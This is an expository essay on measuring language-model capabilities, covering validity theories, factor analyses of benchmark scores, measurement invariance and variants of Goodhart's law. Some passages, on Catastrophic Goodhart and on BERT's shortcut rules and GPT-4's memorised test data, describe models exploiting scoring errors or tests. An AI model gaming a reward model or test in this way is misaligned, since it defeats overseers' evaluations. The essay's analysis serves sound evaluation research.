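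Freiesleben finds the causal account even harder to apply to language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to producing behaviour that resembles human reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, offers the account little support so far, since it has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Identifying the capability with the behaviour itself would turn the causal account into the nomological one, because a model's answers to one set of questions do not cause its answers to another and are only correlated with them.

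Another option is to admit that nobody can yet measure reasoning in a language model. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because people find words like "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what models do. His objection shows that the causal account is hard to satisfy, but the account could still be right about what measurement is. A developer who cannot say what inside the model produced the score might do better to report it without the word "reasoning".

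### Validity without a real construct

Psychologists have often argued that if a test is successful, the attribute it is meant to measure must be real. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that children who judged pitch well also tended to judge brightness and weight well, and took this as proof that intelligence is a real and innate trait. Defenders of the five-factor model of personality argued in 1992 that its traits are real because fictions could hardly explain real-life outcomes. The validity-first view, a recent position in the philosophy of measurement, rejects this inference. On this view, a test is valid if it is useful for its purpose, and it can be useful whether or not a single attribute underlies its scores.

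If a satisfaction survey helps a company keep customers, the company can call it valid without proving that each customer contains some amount of satisfaction. A measure's success also doesn't always show that it matched something that already existed. German foresters developed standard methods for estimating how much timber a forest would yield, and the state then planted uniform forests that were easier to count. The methods then worked better because the forests had changed to suit them.

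The validity-first view allows for real constructs but considers them last. Researchers start with tests that work, then look for a theory that explains why several of them work, and argue that a construct exists only if the theory proves powerful enough. Critics such as Borsboom worry that a concept of validity without truth loses its connection to reality. Defenders reply that this order requires more evidence for more ambitious claims, which seems sensible.

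Goodhart's law is still a problem if the company knows only that its survey predicts repeat business. The company can't foresee what will happen when staff start asking customers for top marks, and will find out only when the prediction fails. A company with even a rough theory of why satisfied customers return could anticipate the problem.

### What Freiesleben asks of a benchmark author

Freiesleben recommends the nomological account because it gives the word "reasoning" more content than the argument-based approach does, without requiring proof that reasoning exists inside a model. He also thinks it suits language models better than it suited people, because psychologists struggle to test the same participants on many constructs, while a researcher can easily run the same model on another benchmark. This partly answers Borsboom's complaint that psychological networks are too sparse.

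Someone designing a test of reasoning should first set out a network of how reasoning relates to specific tasks and other abilities, then write the questions. Freiesleben suggests using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. In his example, scores for reasoning should rise with scores for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

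The author next builds a benchmark for each task. The items for sequence continuation should represent the whole task, so number series alone may not be enough. The models should not have seen the items in training. Scores should agree closely with those from an independent benchmark of the same task. If a company will use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, somebody must also check that the scores predict how well models do this.

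The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. The benchmark's author calculates it for many models and checks whether it correlates with the other abilities as the network predicts. Some studies have reported models with very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores, which would be a mismatch. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. The benchmark's author may instead revise the network, but this changes what they mean by "reasoning". If the correlations then match the network's predictions, the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

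The theory describes human minds, and Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may turn out differently. Freiesleben still wants to start from the human network because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense. That is a good reason to test whether the human pattern holds in language models, but it isn't evidence that the pattern does hold.

The correlations may be a bigger problem, because they come from comparing models that differ in size, age and training. If newer and larger models do better at almost everything, reasoning and emotional intelligence scores will rise together even if each benchmark measures exactly what its author intended. The expected link with working memory would then appear for the same reason, so finding it would be weak evidence of validity. Hood's point about *g* also applies here, since a pattern across many models does not describe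 what happens inside any one of them.

### What it means to say that a model "can"

A network helps to define "reason" in the developer's claim, but "can" also needs defining. A capability is what a system would manage across a range of tasks and conditions, which may differ from what it did on one test. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* starts from an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried.

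The running example is Kevin, who claims he can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer could be luck, so he must succeed reliably. A wrong answer in a dark room doesn't show that he lacks the ability, because the conditions were bad. Even a long run of correct answers may not show that he has it, because he may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

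A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed that it relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that reuses the words of the premises. Its performance fell on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had memorised much of a dataset for testing knowledge of cause and effect.

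Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They sometimes say such a model is "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. An evaluator can check for this by changing the question. If a model is adding when someone asks for 23 plus 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" becomes "the sum of". A model that says 57 because the user told it to answer 57 to everything will fail the first check.

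The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, including different prompts, and discards the answers that were not attempts at the task. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few answers remain, because so few attempts provide little evidence either way.

They admit that the check cannot separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that it is hard to use for a task such as translation, where almost any change to the wording changes the correct answer. Under the definition, one good set of conditions is enough to show that a model can do something, but an evaluator who finds none may not have tried the right prompt.

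### The 90% score under each account

The developer's claim that "this model can reason because it scored 90% on a reasoning test" needs different support on each account:

| Account | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Operationalism | An accurate record of the test and the score. "Reasoning" means no more than this. |
| Nomological network | A stated theory of reasoning, and scores across many models that correlate with other abilities as the theory predicts. |
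| Argument-based validity | A stated interpretation or use of the score, and support for each step from the answers to that conclusion. |
| Causal account | Evidence that reasoning exists in the model and that differences in it cause differences in scores. |
| Validity-first view | Evidence that the score is useful for a stated purpose. Whether the model has a real attribute called reasoning is a separate question. |
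| Conditional analysis of capability | Reliable success on the questions where altered versions show that the model was attempting to reason. |

Now suppose someone changes the names and numbers in the questions, without making them harder, and the model's score drops to 55%. An operationalist would see results from two different tests and have no reason to prefer either. Under the nomological account, the two benchmarks should agree, so the author has to find out what is wrong with at least one of them. Someone who uses the argument-based approach would reject any conclusion about unfamiliar questions, but might still accept the 90% as a guide to how the model handles the published ones. A supporter of the validity-first view would likewise ask whether the score still serves its purpose.

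Borsboom and his colleagues would ask what caused the original 90%. If the model had memorised the answers, the test was measuring memory. Harding and Sharadin would discard the memorised answers and judge the model on the rest. The model might still reason well on those, so the drop to 55% would discredit the developer's evidence without showing that the model cannot reason.

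## How one factor is drawn from many scores, and what it may stand for

Because a single score can mislead, researchers often give several tests and look for what the scores have in common. Factor analysis, a family of statistical methods, does this by accounting for the correlations among many scores with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. If one factor is enough, it is the common factor. Spearman introduced the idea in his 1904 work on intelligence, and *g* is the common factor of mental tests. Several groups have since reported a general factor in the benchmark scores of language models.

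### Recovering a factor from correlations

Suppose a school gives its French pupils separate tests of translation, listening and conversation. The one-factor model assumes that, for each test,

score = loading × factor + remainder

The scores and the factor are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, including the test-specific component and luck. The model assumes that the remainders on different tests are uncorrelated.

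Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for translation, 0.7 for listening and 0.6 for conversation. A pupil whose factor is one standard deviation above average should score 0.8 standard deviations above average in translation. If they score 1.1, their remainder is 0.3. Since the remainders are uncorrelated, two tests can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. The correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between translation and listening, 0.48 between translation and conversation, and 0.42 between listening and conversation.

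The school can't see the factor or the loadings, but it can calculate the correlations and work backwards. If it multiplies the two correlations that involve translation and divides by the third, the other loadings cancel out:

(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64 = 0.8²

The same calculation gives a squared loading of 0.49 (0.7²) for listening and 0.36 (0.6²) for conversation. A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in translation scores but only 36% of the variation in conversation scores.

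This success is no evidence that the model is right. The school had three correlations and three unknown loadings, and almost any three positive correlations would have given an answer. A fourth test makes a check possible. If a writing test has a loading of 0.5, it correlates 0.40 with translation, 0.35 with listening and 0.30 with conversation. Now split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs. Each of the three possible splits gives the same product:

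0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Spearman and his followers looked for this pattern in real scores. If the products differ by more than chance would explain, one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

Published studies usually report the size of a factor as a percentage, which is easy to misread. With the three original French tests, the factor accounts for 50% of all the variation in scores, but 100% of the common variance, the part that the tests share. Principal component analysis (PCA), a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between pupils. Here the first component accounts for 66% of all the variation. This is more than the factor's 50% because PCA has no remainder term, so the component includes some of the variation specific to each test. Even with three uncorrelated tests, the first component would account for a third of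 the variation.

### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern can appear without any general ability. In his sampling model, each test draws at random on many small, independent elements.

To apply this to the school, suppose that French consists of 10,000 words, rules and sounds, and that knowing one of them tells us nothing about whether a pupil knows another. Translation draws on a random 64% of them, listening on 49% and conversation on 36%. A pupil's score is the number of these elements they know. Translation and listening will have about 3,136 elements in common, which is 49% of 64% of the total. Only the shared elements can make the two scores correlate, and the expected correlation is

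3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

The correlation is 0.48 between translation and conversation and 0.42 between listening and conversation, the same as in the one-factor model. A school that ran a factor analysis would find loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A writing test that drew on 25% of the elements would also pass Spearman's check, apart from chance differences in which elements each test drew.

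A defender of *g* could answer that a pupil's general ability is the total number of elements they know. This works very well statistically, since the total correlates 0.8 with translation, and the three scores should no longer correlate among pupils with the same total. But the total is only a count of what the pupil knows, and nothing in the pupil acts on all three tests at once. Learning one more rule raises scores only on the tests that use it.

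Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another alternative in 2006, the mutualism model, in which abilities start out unrelated and then strengthen each other. A pupil who knows more words can follow more of a conversation, which teaches them more words. In a simple version with two abilities, each ability's final level equals the pupil's resources for it plus 0.3 times the final level of the other. A pupil with resources of 10 for vocabulary and 6 for listening reaches about 13.0 and 9.9. Even if the resources are uncorrelated and equally variable across pupils, a correlation develops as the pupils learn, reaching about 0.55 between the final abilities.

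Sometimes the common quantity is simply defined as a combination of the scores. Social scientists calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation, and few think a hidden status causes a person's salary. A pay rise raises a person's status because income is part of it. The school could likewise define French as the average of the three marks, and every pupil would have a value even if the marks were unrelated. A first principal component is also a combination of this kind, with weights that come from the data, though people often discuss it as if it caused the scores.

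A single round of tests can't tell the school which of these structures it is looking at. It would learn more by changing something, for example by giving some pupils a month of practice at translation alone:

| Structure | What "French" is | What should happen after the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Common factor | One ability that affects every test | If the practice improves this ability, all the scores rise, in proportion to their loadings. If it improves only test-specific skill, only translation rises. |
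| Sampling | A large number of independent elements | Each of the other scores rises to the extent that its test uses the practised elements. |
| Mutualism | Abilities that help one another grow | Translation rises first and the other scores follow later. |
| Index | An average of the marks | The index rises. The other scores need not change. |

Researchers could also follow the same pupils for several years. If mutualism is right, pupils with larger vocabularies should later gain more in listening than pupils who started out equally good at listening but knew fewer words. To test the sampling model, researchers could list the elements each test requires and check whether tests that share more elements correlate more strongly. Any real ability may combine these structures, so the results might not clearly favour one.

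### How many factors language models have

Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed 29 models' results on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The statistical fit was below the usual standard, which they expected with so few models.

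In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, and removed redundant ones to leave 591. They expected to find the factors of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on one general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

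Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found two components when it applied PCA to its own data in 2025. One tracked general performance. The other separated out models that were good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch called this second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models typically had this profile.

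These three results conflict less than they seem to. The factors that Burnell and colleagues found were correlated with one another. Comprehension correlated 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. An analyst could run a second factor analysis on these factors and extract a general one, as psychologists often do with human abilities. When there are several factors, many sets of loadings also fit the correlations equally well, and the analyst picks the set that is easiest to interpret. "Three related capabilities" and "one general capability with some narrower ones" can therefore describe much the same data.

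The choice of benchmarks also matters, because an analysis can only find capabilities that the benchmarks test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. With only five benchmarks, other components had little chance of appearing. The same paper finds a correlation of only 0.04 between the coding benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test that was not one of the five. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

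Different sets of tests can produce different factors. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they interpreted as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and contextual harm. A set of mathematics tests would not have revealed a factor for refusals. But more benchmarks don't always mean more factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found that a small number of factors captured most of the structure in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks. All these studies analyse whole-benchmark scores or questions grouped by benchmark, except where they model single questions, as item response theory does. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, also audits benchmarks question by question, because one benchmark may require several capabilities.

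The choice of models can also produce a general factor. Suppose half the models in a study are small and half are large, and that coding and history scores are uncorrelated within each half. If the large models average two standard deviations higher on both tests, the scores will correlate 0.5 across the whole sample, and if the gap is four standard deviations, they will correlate 0.8. The models that Burnell and colleagues used ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A study limited to models of similar size and age might find a much weaker general factor in the same benchmarks.

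Developers may also produce the correlations themselves. A company that trains its models on code, mathematics and science will raise all three scores, even if training on one does nothing for the others. The common cause of the scores would then be the company's budget and priorities. A buyer can't tell from the general factor alone whether a model will do well on a kind of work that no developer has trained for.

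### Does the general factor stand for model size?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis posted publicly in February 2026, Kearns (2025) argues that these general factors partly stand in for model size. Kearns points out that nothing in human populations corresponds to a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's performance from its size or from the computation used in training. If an analyst leaves size out of a factor model, a factor can take its place. Earlier studies provide some evidence for this. Burnell and colleagues found a comprehension factor that correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, and size accounted for 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

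Kearns used later results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The data cover 4,395 openly available models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. In one subtask the model has to detect sarcasm, and in another it has to name the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce.

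All the subtasks correlated positively, at 0.64 on average. Two that involve looking up details in a list correlated 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying correlated only 0.11. Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for some of the agreement between subtasks, but not most of it.

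The parameter count is only a proxy for scale. Two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text, and a recent small model can beat an older large one. The remaining correlation of 0.48 could come from a general capability or from differences in training that the parameter count does not capture, and the leaderboard data can't separate the two.

### The structured capabilities model

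Kearns's own proposal combines the factor model with a scaling law. In the ordinary factor model, each score depends on several capabilities and a remainder. The structured capabilities model keeps this and adds an equation for each capability:

capability = weight × log(size) + the part that size does not explain

Size can then affect a score only through the capabilities. Kearns explains the design by calling size an upstream cause, but also says the model can't establish causes.

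Accuracy can't go above 100%, and on a multiple-choice test even a very bad model will get some answers right by guessing, so accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. Kearns also straightened this curve by subtracting the guessing rate from each score, dividing the result by the share of wrong answers and taking the logarithm. On a test with four options per question, this makes the step from 85% to 95% almost as large as the step from 62.5% to 85%.

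To see what each change contributed, Kearns fitted four versions of the model, with and without size and with raw or transformed scores. Each version had five factors, a number chosen by comparing the data with random data. In the plainest version, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. In the full structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

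The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns transformed the scores, even without a size term. That version had nearly the same factors as the structured model, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance. These results don't support Kearns's conclusion that the structured model removes a dominant factor that was a proxy for scale. Much of the factor's apparent dominance may have come from fitting straight lines to curved relationships. All three large factors in the structured model also still correlated with size, as they should if larger AI models are more capable.

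The measures of fit also gave mixed results. On the transformed scores, the version without size reproduced the correlations slightly better by the usual general measures. The structured model, which includes size, did better on two criteria that combine how likely the data are under a model with a penalty for extra parameters. It seems that size is useful information about the scores and that adding it changed the factors little.

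### Predicting subtasks left out of the fitting

If a factor represents a capability, it should help to predict scores on tests that were not used to find it. Kearns therefore left out each of the 19 subtasks in turn, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict scores on the missing one. Kearns fitted the prediction rule only to the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask, so it had to extrapolate to the best-performing models.

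The main rival was a method called observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses principal components as capabilities, so it has no remainder term to absorb the quirks of individual tests. Kearns expected it to generalise worse for that reason. The first component always took up at least 73% of the variation. A third method predicted scores from the parameter count alone. These were the average squared errors on the best performers, measured on the transformed scale:

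| Method | Average error | Error without the "temporal sequences" subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model had the lowest average error, but its advantage over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). It won on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and the probability of getting at least 12 heads in 19 flips of a fair coin is about 18%. About 70% of the difference between the two averages came from one subtask, "temporal sequences", on which both methods did badly.

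Both methods predicted the missing subtasks far better than the parameter count did. If the factors were only stand-ins for the parameter count, they could not have done so much better than it. Something the subtasks share carries over to a subtask the analyst has not used.

The result may not hold for very different tasks. The missing subtasks came from the same collection as the others, in the same multiple-choice format and with the same software scoring the answers, although Kearns describes them as out-of-distribution benchmarks. A model that is good at picking letters from a list would have an advantage on all 19. Predicting how well models write long programs or use a web browser would be a much harder test of whether the factors are general.

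### Whether human tests have the same structure in models

Psychologists interpret a person's score using loadings that came from other people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that these loadings need not hold for language models, which are outside the population the test was designed for. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 in people. If someone scores two standard deviations above average on the test, the best estimate is that they are 1.6 standard deviations above average on the factor. If the loading among language models were only 0.3, the same score would suggest 0.6. A loading that low is quite possible for vocabulary, since a model can meet almost every word in its training text without being good at much else.

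Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. They check whether two groups have the same factors, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether members of both groups with the same level of the factor get the same average score on each item. On ability tests, there is some reason to doubt that humans and AI models have the same factors, since Ilić and Gignac could not fit the human factors to their 591 models. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave six chatbots a chemistry test and a university entrance exam that students had also taken. They found questions that were easier or harder for chatbots than for students of the same overall ability. A total score can hide such differences because they partly cancel out.

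Questionnaires about personality or attitudes, which have no right answers, provide more evidence. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared people with three language models on two established personality questionnaires. The factor structure found in people's answers did not appear in the models' answers. The researchers concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in models, and that models may not have those traits at all.

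*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) studied 37 models that answered surveys in place of human respondents. Its questionnaires have subscales, groups of questions about separate aspects of a trait. One on engagement at work, for example, has subscales for vigour, dedication and absorption. The paper compares how strongly questions correlate across subscales and within them, to see whether the subscales measure different things. In the human data, 4 of the 12 pairs of subscales were too similar to tell apart. In the models' answers, an average of 67% of the pairs were. A model can match the average human answer to each question and still fail this check. A researcher who used that model's answers to study how vigour relates to dedication would get the wrong result.

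A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (October 2026), found that answers to different questions correlated 0.36 on average in a typical chatbot-style model, compared with 0.22 among 263 people. The first component accounted for 49% of the variation in the model's answers and 28% in people's. The correlations were higher in the models because the models answered different questions too similarly, although higher correlations are usually taken as a sign that a questionnaire is reliable.

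In both of these papers, the variation was among simulated respondents produced by one model. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) instead compared models with one another. It gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between them. This result suggests a general factor of machine personality but may not be enough to establish one.

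Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) suggest a more mundane explanation: response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question, such as agreeing with every statement. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, they tested 56 models with questionnaires and behavioural tasks on personality and attitudes to risk, and compared them with large human samples. According to *GYROval* (2026), a later paper on cultural values that summarises their results, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's. A person who agrees with "I enjoy taking risks" will usually disagree with "I prefer to play safe". If models tend to agree with both, some more than others, their answers to the two statements will correlate across models, and a factor analysis will find a strong factor that has nothing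 to do with risk.

This explanation does not directly apply to ability tests, where agreeing with everything earns no marks. Failing the invariance check does not prove that the models have no traits, because human groups often fail it too. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of emancipative values, which covers attitudes to personal freedom and equality, is not invariant across countries, and that its creator rejects the strict requirement. Other researchers reply that ignoring the requirement distorts comparisons. For people, though, there is at least separate evidence about how they live and vote. For most of these questionnaires, nobody has yet shown that a model's score predicts how the model behaves outside the questionnaire.

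## What happens to a proxy when people select or train on it

A school that trusts its French test can use it in two ways. It can choose pupils by their scores, perhaps for an exchange trip, or it can try to raise the scores. Both put pressure on the test, but they affect its link with French differently. A simplified version of the factor model shows how:

score = ability + test-specific component

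Suppose the two parts are independent and normally distributed across pupils, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between the score and ability is then 0.71.

### Choosing pupils by their scores

If the school chooses a pupil with a score of 3, that pupil's expected ability is 1.5, because ability and the test-specific component have the same distribution and so each contributes half of any score on average. If the pupil then takes a second test, with its own test-specific component, the best guess for the new score is also 1.5.

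This is what happens as the school becomes choosier:

| Pupils chosen | Average score | Average ability | Correlation between score and ability among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

Stricter selection still raises the chosen pupils' average ability, at half the rate of their average score, so it remains worthwhile. The correlation between score and ability falls because their scores are close together while their abilities still vary a good deal. A school that checked the test only on the pupils it had chosen might wrongly conclude that the test was poor.

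### Raising the scores

Suppose that a training programme raises every pupil's ability by 0.1 and the test-specific component by 0.9, so scores rise by 1.0. Before the programme, pupils who scored a point higher had on average 0.5 more ability, so someone who relied on that trend would predict an ability gain of 0.5, five times the real one. The trend correctly describes how untrained pupils differ from each other, but it needn't hold for changes caused by training. A term in France might raise ability by 0.9 and the test-specific component by 0.1, and then the trend would underestimate the gain in ability.

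Checking the correlation would not reveal the problem, because the programme adds the same amount to everyone's score. The pupils stay in the same order, and the correlation with ability is still 0.71. The school can still use the test to rank this year's pupils. But it can't compare them with last year's, or with pupils at a school that didn't run the programme, because at any given score a trained pupil has on average 0.4 less ability than an untrained one.

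### Four types of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can weaken its relationship with the goal. In the first, called regressional, selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score, which is why a pupil who scores 3 has an expected ability of 1.5. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but the school can allow for it by halving the scores.

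In the extremal type, selection picks cases where the old relationship no longer holds. The first few thousand words of French help a great deal in conversation, but rare literary words hardly help. A school that knows only beginners might find that vocabulary predicts conversation very well, then pick the pupils with the largest vocabularies and find that they converse less well than it expected. Manheim and Garrabrant separate this case, where the school has simplified a relationship that was always curved, from cases where the relationship itself changes. For example, wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds they were designed for.

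The causal type requires somebody to intervene. The training programme is an example, since the school acts on a cause of the score that has little effect on ability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which help pupils on two different tests. If all the pupils become equally skilled test-takers, differences in that skill no longer contribute to the correlation between the two sets of scores, so the correlation drops. The training programme adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't lower the correlation, and anyone who defines Goodhart effects by a falling correlation will miss it.

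The adversarial type involves a second party with different aims. A tutor who wants his own pupils to get places on the exchange trip can put forward those whose vocabulary test scores overstate their French. The school will then pick too many of his pupils, even though it has offered him nothing. In other cases, the person using the proxy creates the problem by paying for results. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

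These types overlap. The same training programme is a causal case if the school runs it because it believes the programme works, but an adversarial one, from the school's point of view, if a teacher runs it to earn a bonus. The difference mainly affects the remedy. A school can check for an honest mistake by trying the programme on a few pupils and testing them another way, but if it pays bonuses, it also has to expect teachers to look for the next weakness in the test.

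### Why the tails matter

In the table above, stricter selection always led to more able pupils being chosen. That result depends on the tails of the distributions, the parts far from the average. The normal distribution has light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows, so an enormous value is much more likely than in a normal distribution.

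Suppose that one pupil in a thousand has seen the answers and gains 10 points. If the school takes everyone who scores above 3, their average ability is 1.66, only slightly less than it would be without the cheats. If it takes those above 5, the average falls to 0.45, because five in six of them have seen the answers. Above 7, the average is 0.03, about the same as if the school had chosen pupils at random. This error isn't strictly heavy-tailed, because cheating never adds more than 10 points, whereas a heavy-tailed error has no upper limit. At still higher thresholds, even the cheats therefore need some ability, and the average rises again.

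*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about selection above a threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value (here, that the test-specific component is independent of ability). The first also assumes that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. If the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of whatever passes falls back to the population average. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is only as bad as not selecting at all.

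The second theorem covers errors with very light tails, where the chance that an error above *t* also exceeds *t* + 1 shrinks to zero as *t* grows. The normal distribution meets this condition. In its standard form, about 2% of values above 3 also exceed 4, but only about 0.1% of values above 6 exceed 7. If the true value has no upper limit, its average among those selected rises without limit as selection gets stricter.

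Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on language models trained with human feedback, where a second model, fitted to people's ratings, scores the answers. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, partly to limit the damage from errors in the scoring. If those errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty is not guaranteed to do so. The model could give a hugely overrated answer rarely enough to incur almost no penalty, yet often enough to raise its average score by any amount. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores from real scoring models looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

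### When harder selection does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers. They call the Goodhart effect weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative. If the measure is a test score and the goal is ability, a negative correlation means that among the top-scoring pupils, those with higher scores tend to have less ability.

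This can happen when the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose ability lies between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 3. A pupil with an ability of 0 needs an error of at least 3 to pass, while a pupil with an ability of 1 needs only 2. Under a power law, pupils who need a larger error overshoot the threshold by more, on average, when they pass. If the probability density of the error falls with its fifth power, the weaker pupil scores 4.0 on average when they pass, and the stronger pupil scores 3.67. As the threshold rises, the average ability of the pupils who pass first increases, then falls back to the school average.

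El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from such results. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, they suggest choosing no fewer than the top 49% of candidates. With 0.99, the limit is 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits, which would rule out almost all competitive selection, don't apply in general. In the normal model, choosing the top 0.1% works well even though the correlation is only 0.71. When the goal and the error both follow power laws, selection may not become harmful until only about one candidate in four million is chosen. If the goal has the heavier tail, selection never becomes harmful, and the correlation among top scorers approaches 1.

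El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows them. The goal was the user's satisfaction, calculated with a correct estimate of this drift. The measure underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. The highest score any version reached on the goal was 56,539.

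*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and defines the types by what happens to the goal itself. In the benign form, the correlation disappears but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The normal model is benign under these definitions, and it stays benign when ability and the test-specific component are correlated, provided that ability varies more.

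They also give an example in which the goal is never negative and large errors occur mostly when the goal is close to zero, as when only the weakest pupils steal the answers to a test. As the threshold rises, the average goal among those selected falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. The effect of selection therefore depends on who makes the large errors as well as on how heavy the error's tail is.

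| Ability | Test-specific component | What happens to average ability as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | It keeps rising. |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | It rises to a plateau and stays there. |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | It rises, then falls back to the average of the whole group. |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and largest when ability is low | It falls towards zero. |

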